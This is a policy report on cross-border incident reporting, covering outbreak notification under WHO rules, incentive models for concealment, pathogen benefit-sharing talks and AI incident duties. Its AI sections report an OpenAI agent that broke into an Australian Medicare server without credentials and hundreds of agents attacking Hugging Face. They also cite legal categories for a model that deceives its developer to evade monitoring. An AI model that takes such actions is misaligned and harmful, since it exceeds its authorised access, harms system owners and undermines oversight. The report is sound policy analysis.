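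If an outbreak looks serious enough, WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting the affected state and a committee of outside experts. WHO's recommendations about travel and trade are "non-binding advice". A country whose restrictions go further and seriously disrupt international travel or trade must send WHO its reasons within 48 hours, but it faces no penalty if the reasons are poor.

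In 2024 the member states amended the regulations, and the changes took effect for most of them on 19 September 2025. The amendments added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that needs a coordinated international response and meets, or is at high risk of meeting, three other conditions: it is spreading widely among states, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption. Each state must also name an authority to coordinate how it carries out the rules. *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), a paper from the South Centre, a think tank run jointly by developing countries, welcomes a new financing mechanism meant to help poorer states carry out the rules, but warns that WHO has limited authority to act on access to medicines. The Independent Panel's *It’s time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026), a statement from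 the group that reviewed the world's response to COVID-19, calls the improvements significant. However, the amendments kept the 24-hour deadline and added no penalty for missing it.

### From SARS to Omicron

The first known patients with SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus, fell ill in China's Guangdong province in November 2002. WHO heard about the outbreak on 10 February 2003 from an email about a strange contagious disease, and China confirmed 305 cases and five deaths the next day. Ten days later, an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. The Chinese government went on hiding cases in Beijing until a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, exposed the false figures in April. The epidemic infected about 8,100 people and killed 774. Under the three-disease list, China had no legal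 duty to notify anyone of the outbreak.

By the time of COVID-19, China had a duty to report such outbreaks to WHO. Doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in late December 2019. On 31 December, WHO's office in China found a statement about the cluster on the website of the city's health commission, and WHO's headquarters saw a report on ProMED. WHO asked China for confirmation on 1 January and got an answer on 3 January, a day later than required. That delay mattered less than China's failure to share what its scientists were learning. Government laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by the first days of January, but it wasn't made public until 11 January, when a scientist in Shanghai published it without permission. Officials admitted only on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

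WHO was slow as well. On 22 and 23 January, its expert committee split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. The director-general declared one only on 30 January, when the virus had already reached 18 other countries. Many governments then did little for weeks.

The first news of SARS, before the 2005 International Health Regulations, took about twelve weeks to reach WHO. The first news of COVID-19, after them, took about three weeks, but in both cases it came from unofficial or local sources. The best measurement of detection and reporting times is in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection* (Chan and colleagues, 2010), which covers 281 outbreaks that WHO had verified between 1996 and 2009. The median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from 29.5 days in 1996 to 13.5 days in 2009, and the median time from the start to public communication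 fell from 40 days to 19.

This is a large gain, because an outbreak that doubles every week grows almost fivefold in 16 days. But the study can't show that the new rules caused it. They had been in force for only the last two and a half of the study's fourteen years, and email, mobile phones and automatic searches of online news spread during the same period. The sample also leaves out any outbreak that a government hid completely, so the true delays were probably longer.

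In November 2021 South Africa followed the international reporting rules. Its scientists found a heavily mutated form of the COVID-19 virus, soon named Omicron, reported it to WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. Within a day Britain had banned flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and the United States and many other countries soon imposed restrictions too, against WHO's advice. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at sequencing viruses. The Netherlands later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had reported anything, so the bans came too late to keep the variant out of Europe. Other governments learned from the bans that reporting promptly can lead to travel restrictions.

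### The incentive to conceal

A simple model describes a government's choice between reporting an outbreak and hiding it. Let R be the loss from the restrictions that other countries impose once they know about the outbreak, and B the value of the help that a reporting state receives. If the state hides the outbreak, others find out anyway with probability q, and the state then suffers the same restrictions plus a penalty P, such as lost trust.

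A state that reports ends up with B − R. A state that hides expects to lose q(R + P). Reporting is the better choice when B − R is greater than −q(R + P), which rearranges to

B + q(R + P) > R

or, solving for the chance of discovery,

q > (R − B) / (R + P)

With R = 10, B = 2 and P = 3, the state reports only if q exceeds 8/13, or about 0.62. It needs to think discovery clearly more likely than not. The numbers are invented, but they allow a comparison of different remedies:

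| Change | The state reports if q exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| Double the penalty for hiding, to 6 | 0.50 |
| Raise the help from 2 to 5 | 0.38 |
| Halve the restrictions, but only for states that report | 0.23 |

With these figures, leniency towards honest states does the most good. Governments did not offer South Africa this leniency, and WHO cannot make them offer it.

The model helps to explain why reporting a big reactor accident should be easier than reporting an outbreak. Even a state that gets no help does better to report once the chance of discovery, q, exceeds 10/13, or about 0.77. After the Chernobyl accident, discovery was close to certain. The Soviet government either did not realise this or, as Shcherbina claimed, did not yet know how much there was to report. For outbreaks, q used to be low, but unofficial reports have raised it, which may have encouraged disclosure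 as much as the legal duty to report has.

*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2011), by the economists Anup Malani and Ramanan Laxminarayan, offers a more realistic model. It treats reporting as a signalling game, in which a government has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak and its trading partners draw conclusions from what it says or fails to say. Partners who fear an undetected outbreak may restrict trade even with a silent country. This encourages reporting, because a government can lose trade even if its secret is never discovered, whereas in the simple model it would lose nothing. If the simple model is changed so that a silent country loses 2 even when it isn't caught, the threshold in the example drops from 0.62 to about 0.55.

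Their second, less intuitive result is that better diagnostic tests may make governments less willing to report, because partners take a report backed by a reliable test more seriously and impose harsher restrictions. In the simple model, if better tests raise R from 10 to 14, the threshold rises to about 0.71. Giving a country better laboratories could therefore reduce reporting unless the country is also protected from the consequences. Malani and Laxminarayan are more optimistic about informal surveillance, such as news reports and rumours, which spreads information without the government's consent and is less likely to discourage disclosure.

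The biggest weakness of both models is that they treat the government as a single decision-maker. In Wuhan, the police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. A local official who reports an outbreak risks dismissal and gets little of the foreign help, so reporting can look much worse to that official than to the national government. A government may also conceal an outbreak without deciding to, because nobody below it wants to pass on bad news.

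### Paying for pathogens

Another way to change the calculation is to raise B. This idea goes back to a dispute in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to WHO's laboratories because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with a scheme under which companies that use the influenza network contribute money, vaccines or other products in return.

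The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, would extend this bargain to other pathogens through a pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their production of vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, with at least half of it donated. Negotiators could not agree on how the system should work, so they left that to an annex. BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026) explains that no country can begin to ratify the agreement until the annex is finished. The agreement would then need 60 ratifications to enter into force.

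The main disagreement is about when payment becomes due. By December 2025 more than 80 states, mostly developing countries, had backed draft contracts that would bind users from the moment they get access to a pathogen. The European Union and other rich countries object that such terms would slow research and burden small companies, and might lead firms and scientists to get their material elsewhere. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two proposed models. In the African states' "federated" model, the countries that supply pathogens keep control of the material and raw data, and users get access through national or regional centres. The EU's "hybrid" model would link existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with more than one route to access. Both models include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, some form of binding contract, and a permanent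 identifier for each sample for tracing the sample and its sequence.

Tracing matters to suppliers because a company that has a virus's genetic sequence may not need a physical sample. Pakistan, speaking for its region, addressed this point at the opening of the November talks, arguing that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

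States now bargain over notification itself. Many, mostly developed ones, want a country to tell WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Others reply that scientists sometimes find new viruses in remote animal populations where they threaten nobody, and that a risk assessment should come first. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes a delegate from a developing country who said their country would accept no duty to share while rich countries refuse to share benefits at an early stage. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, but the delegate's position fits the model.

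A government has to decide whether to report when it has a handful of cases, long before anyone knows if they will lead to a pandemic. Suppose it values the promised vaccines at 20 but sees only a 5% chance that the outbreak will become a pandemic emergency. The promise then adds just 1 to B, and the threshold in the example falls from 0.62 to 0.54. Even this overstates the promise's effect, because WHO would distribute the vaccines according to need, and a country that had hidden its outbreak could receive them too. Benefits that went to the reporting country during the outbreak would have a stronger effect, but they would be harder to get from companies, because companies have nothing to sell at that stage.

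The negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and gave themselves another year. Their ninth round ended on 13 November without an agreement, though the Brazilian co-chair said there had been considerable progress on both access and benefits. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that further rounds will follow in January, February and March, so that the World Health Assembly can receive a finished annex in May 2027. Ratification would take more time after that.

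On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO and stop taking part in the negotiations. His government rejected the 2024 amendments to the health regulations in July 2025, a day before the deadline, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The US government has since sought pathogen samples through separate health-aid deals with African governments. American drug companies could still sign PABS contracts with WHO, since these would bind the companies and not their governments. But the aid deals give countries less reason to wait for the annex and the companies less reason to pay for access through it.

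## Reporting AI incidents across borders

The nuclear convention and the health regulations oblige governments to tell their neighbours about reactor accidents and outbreaks, but no treaty obliges them to do so for AI accidents. Existing reporting duties come from domestic or European laws. These require companies to report to the government that made the law, which may not be the government of the country where the damage occurred. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health data portal, and OpenAI didn't tell Australia until September.

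### The Medicare portal breach

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agency Services Australia runs a website of Medicare statistics. In November 2026 the responsible minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline.

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then found a way to run instructions on the Medicare server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the site's program files and settings and created a small test file. It retrieved both public and non-public files, as *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*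 (Coker, 2026) also reports. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's instructions for such tips, *Report a cyber security system risk*, concern "potential" risks and ask people not to test its systems, so the address was an odd choice for reporting an actual break-in. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

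The total delay was therefore:

54 days to detect + 29 days to report + 9 days to reach senior government = 92 days

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations, and that his government was looking at three other systems the agent might have compromised. His complaint is fair for the 29 days when OpenAI knew about the breach and Australia did not. But more than half of the delay came before anybody knew, and Australia was responsible for the last nine days.

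OpenAI was also slow to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted the company days later.

Late detection was one of the main concerns at the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, which The Future Society organised in London in December 2025. The think tank's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed session of 36 experts from 12 countries, who observed that AI incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. This point drew notable support in discussion but was not an agreed conclusion. The 2026 cases support it, since neither Services Australia nor OpenAI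 had a routine that caught the intrusion when it happened.

### What counts as an incident

A company that knows about an event still has to decide whether the law requires a report. The Athens participants identified three disagreements about what counts as an incident. Some definitions cover only proven damage, while others include near misses. Some exclude deliberate misuse of a system that worked as designed, such as a fraud using a faked video. It is also unclear whether a gradual effect, such as widespread job losses, is an incident.

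The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Its common reporting framework, published in February 2025, is a form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it. A shared form would let officials in different countries compare cases, but companies do not have to fill it in.

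California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and sets a high bar. It recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage in a single event, materialises and causes harm.
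- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last can be a near miss. California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

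OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and compromise confidential information. The Medicare breach seems to fit that description. OpenAI published the request on 21 August, nine days after its security team had documented the breach and 20 days before it told Australia. Its policy staff may not have known about the breach, but if the company thought such events should be reportable, it could have reported this one without waiting for a law.

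### Who must be told, and how soon

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Authority of the member state where it happened |
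| EU AI Act and code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | The same harms, plus a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | "Without undue delay" in the Act; in the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority |
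| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | A state office |
| China, generative AI rules of 2023 | Illegal content | Prompt, with no fixed number of hours | The relevant authorities |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules of 2025 | Network incidents above set levels of damage | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators | Regulators and, for critical infrastructure, the police |
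| OECD framework | Harm from an AI system | None; voluntary | Any body that adopts it |

Some of these duties have yet to take effect. New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone its main rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or later, so the reporting duty attached to them has little to apply to yet. The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The code of practice that adds deadlines to this duty is voluntary, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law with incident reporting.

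When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53's main deadline as 15 days from the incident. The enacted text, which CounselStack reproduces, counts from discovery, which in the Medicare breach came almost eight weeks after the incident. New York's 72 hours start later still, when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer that takes a month to make that determination could comply with New York's rule and still report later than California would allow.

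None of these rules imposes a general duty to notify foreign governments. The EU's high-risk rules come closest. If harm happened in France, for example, an American company would report it to the French authority, which would have to inform the European Commission. Notice would cross borders, but only into and within the Union. California's officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the list includes no foreign recipient. The 24-hour duty leaves slightly more room for foreign notice, because it refers to any suitable public safety agency "with jurisdiction". A lawyer might argue that this includes a foreign police force when the lives at risk are abroad, though California's lawmakers probably didn't have that in mind.

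Other countries will probably want more than this. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment review of how California is carrying out SB 53, expects many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders.

### Would any duty have helped Australia?

The documents show only that OpenAI had discovered the breach by 12 August. If it did so that day, California's deadline would have fallen on 27 August, but the law probably required no report because nobody died or was injured. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August if the state's law had been in force and the breach had met its similarly high threshold.

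The EU code is the most likely to apply, because it requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches. A report would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before Australia heard about the breach. But the code may not cover an internal agent that broke into a system outside Europe, and the report would have gone to the EU, which had no duty to forward it to Australia. Chinese law sets the shortest deadlines, but it requires the network's operator to report. Under a similar Australian rule, that duty would have fallen on Services Australia, which didn't know about the breach.

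Australia's data breach law concerns personal information, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed any. Services Australia had already encountered a related domestic gap. In its 2022 plans, it acknowledged that it could not compel outside organisations to share information about breaches affecting credentials it had issued, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

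So none of these duties would clearly have brought Australia earlier notice. Even a perfect version of the New York rule, with the report going straight to Canberra, would have cut only the middle part of the delay, from 29 days to three. The prime minister's office would still have waited 66 days (54 + 3 + 9). If OpenAI had also been required to review its agents' network activity weekly, and had caught the breach that way, the wait would have been at most 19 days (7 + 3 + 9). The weekly review would then have saved at least 47 days, compared with 26 from the shorter deadline.

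Australia can get such reports without a treaty. The Labor government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and that legislation could require any developer with Australian customers to report harm in Australia directly to a staffed office. This would work reasonably well for companies that want to sell there, but it would do little about a foreign military laboratory or a developer with no Australian business.

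### What happens after a report

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with only anonymised and aggregated information, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to be frank, but a foreign government, or another developer with the same weakness, may learn of the problem a year later and in too little detail to act on it.

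*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. Transcripts and server logs may be the only trace of what an agent did, and OpenAI could reconstruct the Medicare breach months later only because it still had the records. The Athens participants warned that reporting rules without enforcement lead to faster documentation of incidents but do not prevent them, and that regulators often lack the expertise to interpret a disclosure or the authority to act on it.

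They also found it difficult to give companies good reasons to disclose. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack itself. California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then issued a subpoena, while the US Federal Trade Commission was reportedly widening its own inquiry. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball contrasts these actions with a federal safety framework that leaves companies to regulate themselves. The attorney general has also sued OpenAI, accusing it of careless testing and of misleading the public about how strictly it controlled the tests. Granting companies immunity for disclosing attacks would be unfair to victims such as Hugging Face. But without it, other companies may conclude that disclosure brings punishment, as South Africa's neighbours could have concluded from the Omicron travel bans.

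A company has the strongest incentive to stay silent when the victim has noticed nothing, because the incident is then unlikely to be discovered. Hugging Face had noticed the attack and could have gone public. Services Australia had noticed nothing, so OpenAI deserves some credit for telling the agency at all, although by September OpenAI was already under scrutiny and had reason to expect more.

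California may soon require more. In November, a state report with recommendations from outside experts proposed wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A shutdown power would give officials a way to act on an urgent report.

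### When a report can spread the danger

OpenAI could safely tell Services Australia everything, because one agency owned the faulty server and could repair it. A report about a flaw that everyone shares is riskier, because attackers can also learn from it where to look.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US standards agency NIST adopted to resist future quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the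 exact dates of discovery.

Software researchers have long handled this kind of risk through staged disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the two agree to keep it secret for a period, often about 90 days. After the maker releases a repair, the researcher publishes the details so that others can check and learn from them. This way, most of the people who need the repair can get it before most attackers know about the flaw.

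With mathematics that much of the internet shares, nobody can simply issue a repair. Thousands of organisations have to replace their cryptography, which usually takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027, and few others are likely to be faster. The stages therefore have to follow how much each audience needs to know:

1. The US government got the companies' report first.
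2. At least one ally followed. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).
3. The public got a warning and an instruction to switch, without technical details.
4. The methods remain secret, and the companies have given no date for publishing them.

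Even a vague warning reveals that a weakness exists, which makes it worth looking for, and each reassurance about what is unaffected narrows the search. Anyone can now rule out the post-quantum standards. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, so that can be ruled out too.

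Too little detail also causes trouble. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) quotes both. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the conflicting warnings unsettled markets, and how officials, Anthropic and OpenAI then coordinated their statements to calm people. A single agreed text on the first day would have avoided much of this. In September, Australian government staff had similarly feared that OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach before they were ready.

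Staged disclosure favours whoever hears first. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American networks, so a government that learns of a weakness early could use it against states that hear later. No public evidence shows that this has happened here, but a rival would be foolish to assume that it won't. A rival might also find the weakness itself, as two companies did separately within months. They acknowledge in their statement that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". Secrecy gives people more time to make the switch, but nobody outside the companies and the governments they briefed can judge how much.

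Telling China or Russia how the attack works would let a capable adversary use it against anyone who had not yet switched to the new standards. Both countries can still act on the public warning, since the advice to adopt those standards works anywhere. For a flaw like this, a useful notice to a rival includes what to replace and by when, but not the attack method.

### Proposals for a mandatory regime

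*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) makes the most detailed proposal. Ortega works at Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model poses no unacceptable risk. For example, the case might claim that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training to find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting.

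An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case. If such a person exploited a flaw with the model's help, the developer would have to report it even if no damage followed. This is a clever way to avoid the disagreement over definitions, because near misses count automatically and the list of reportable events grows with the model's abilities. Its weakness is that the developer writes the claims and could keep them vague, which would make them harder to contradict. Somebody would therefore have to check the cases before release.

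The developer would notify a US agency within 24 hours of discovery. The agency could coordinate an emergency response and investigate with extensive access to the model, including some access to its internal workings. It could then order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. The state laws don't include this last power, which would be useful when several companies share a faulty tool or a careless contractor, as they did in the AI security tests of 2026.

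New York's 72-hour deadline gives a company more time to work out what happened before it reports. A first report after 24 hours will often be wrong in places, but that is tolerable if the company can correct it, as California allows through amended reports. A 72-hour deadline is too slow to warn anyone about malware that spreads worldwide in two days. For the Medicare breach, the difference between the two deadlines would have been two days out of 92.

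### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

Ortega justifies each part of the proposal by citing American practice in aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous organisms, where accidents can also kill thousands. The comparison works well for domestic rules but is less exact across borders.

International aviation rules require the country where a crash or serious incident happens to notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country of the airline that operated it. Each may send a representative to the investigation, whose sole purpose is to prevent further accidents. This works partly because a crash is hard to miss and the wreckage is on the notifying country's soil. With an AI agent, the developer usually holds the records and the country where the harm happened may not know that anything is wrong, so the developer's country has to notify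 it. The aviation rules also exclude military aircraft, while the same AI model may have both civilian and military users.

Nuclear notification is the closer model because it runs from the source to the victim. But it depends mainly on the victim being able to detect an accident independently, and AI incidents lack a comparable means of detection. Sweden could detect Chernobyl's fallout with an air filter, which made Soviet silence pointless after two days. The nearest equivalent for AI is good record-keeping by the owners of systems that agents might attack, and Services Australia's experience with this is not encouraging.

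Aviation's system for reporting near misses could be copied more directly for AI. Since 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected their confidential reports of mistakes and removed the names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. Nuclear regulators likewise exchange confidential accounts of minor failures through an international system. The Athens participants favoured a similar split for AI, with mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. AI companies may be more reluctant than airlines to take part, because an account of how a model escaped its controls can also reveal what the model can do.

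Failures inside laboratories need more than a voluntary reporting channel. Ortega's proposal covers only models in public use and would have missed both the Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face. Ortega accepts that developers could also write security cases for internal use. California and New York ask whether an incident involved internal use (IRMI sets out New York's reporting provisions), but their reporting thresholds are so high that they exclude most internal incidents.

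A simpler rule would require a report whenever an AI system enters someone else's computers without authorisation, even if it does no damage or the model is not on sale. This is unlikely to flood regulators, since Anthropic found only four serious cases when it searched its own transcripts. The developer could send the same short report to its own government and to the owner of the computers, in whatever country, so that the owner could start repairs without waiting for two governments to talk.

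## Crisis channels and contingency plans

A short report to the owner of a hacked server is enough when the damage is small and the owner can repair it alone. When hospitals are failing, or an intrusion looks like the start of an attack, two governments have to deal with each other within hours, and they lose much of that time if they must first find out whom to call. A contingency plan that two states share should therefore contain:

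- a trigger, so that officials don't spend the first hours arguing about whether the event is serious enough
- named contacts who are on duty at all times and have permission to answer
- a way to prove that a message is genuine
- an order of actions, starting with whatever stops the harm
- offers of help, with the terms agreed in advance
- rehearsals

Governments have tried all six since 1963, though seldom in a single agreement.

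### What the Cold War arrangements did

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the hotline, which opened that August. It carried teleprinter messages rather than voice, because text gave the reader time to translate and think. Each side wrote in its own language. The operators used each coding tape only once, so a message that decoded into readable text almost certainly came from the right sender. They tested the line every hour.

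The hotline's first serious use came in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the leaders exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the scene only to investigate. Soviet officers watching those aircraft might otherwise have suspected that the United States was joining the war. The line had been tested hourly, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later recalled that it ended at the Pentagon and that staff had to extend it to the White House that morning.

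The 1963 agreement did not specify when either side had to use the link. A 1971 agreement did so for nuclear accidents, requiring each government to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The weapon's owner must also immediately try to disarm or destroy it. An AI channel would need similar duties to warn the other side and stop the system.

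The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships used to harass each other at close range, and in May 1967 the destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet ships in two days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals, and not aim guns or missile launchers at its ships in mock attacks. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from both navies met every year to review them. The US Navy reported far fewer dangerous encounters afterwards, though relations between the two countries were also improving. The agreement could not settle political quarrels. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, because the governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

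The nuclear risk reduction centres, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, exchange notices in fixed formats around the clock, mostly about missile launches and treaty matters. By early 2023 the two sides had sent more than 25,000 notices under the New START treaty alone. This routine traffic ensures that someone who knows the equipment is always on duty. In November 2024, when Russia fired a new type of missile at Ukraine, the Kremlin said an automatic notice had gone to the United States 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed a brief warning.

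In 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. The Obama administration used the link in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The warning was delivered, but officials later described Russia's reply as noncommittal.

The second nuclear convention of 1986 covers emergency assistance. A country in trouble can ask any other party for help, directly or through the IAEA, even if the accident happened elsewhere. It must say what it needs, and the country it asks must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but may refuse. The convention also settles questions that would otherwise delay help, such as who directs foreign experts (normally the country that asked for them), who pays and who can sue. Governments list available teams and equipment with the agency in advance. After woodcutters in Georgia found abandoned radioactive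 sources in December 2001, the IAEA arranged help, and hospitals in France and Russia treated two of the men. The agency also runs exercises, including one in June 2025 that simulated an accident at a Romanian power station and involved more than 75 countries.

### Calls that nobody answered

China and the United States have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998, and they agreed on one between their defence ministries in 2008. The hotlines' record in emergencies is poor. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 landed on the island. The US ambassador spent about twelve hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official.

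In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks, including meetings on safety at sea, because the Speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. In February 2023, just after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and later said that the Americans had not created a proper atmosphere.

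Better equipment would not have helped in any of these cases. Chinese officers may lack permission to speak before the party leadership has chosen a position, and Beijing also uses silence to show displeasure. But it does not always refuse calls. In October 2020 and January 2021, the top American general, Mark Milley, reached his Chinese counterpart by telephone and told him that the United States was not about to attack.

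In its account of the US and Chinese leaders' meeting in Beijing in May 2026, China urged both sides to "make better use of communication channels", including military ones, as CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* notes. In September the two militaries promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

### The American-Chinese channel for AI incidents

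The Biden administration held only one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. At the Beijing summit two years later, the governments agreed to try again (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first exchange took place during trade talks in the United States in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the trade talks, then announced in an interview a hotline or "incident line" for AI emergencies and a further meeting in Shenzhen about two months later (Phoenix TV, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026).

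Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September. Each government then published its own text, and ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), announces an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel "for AI incidents".

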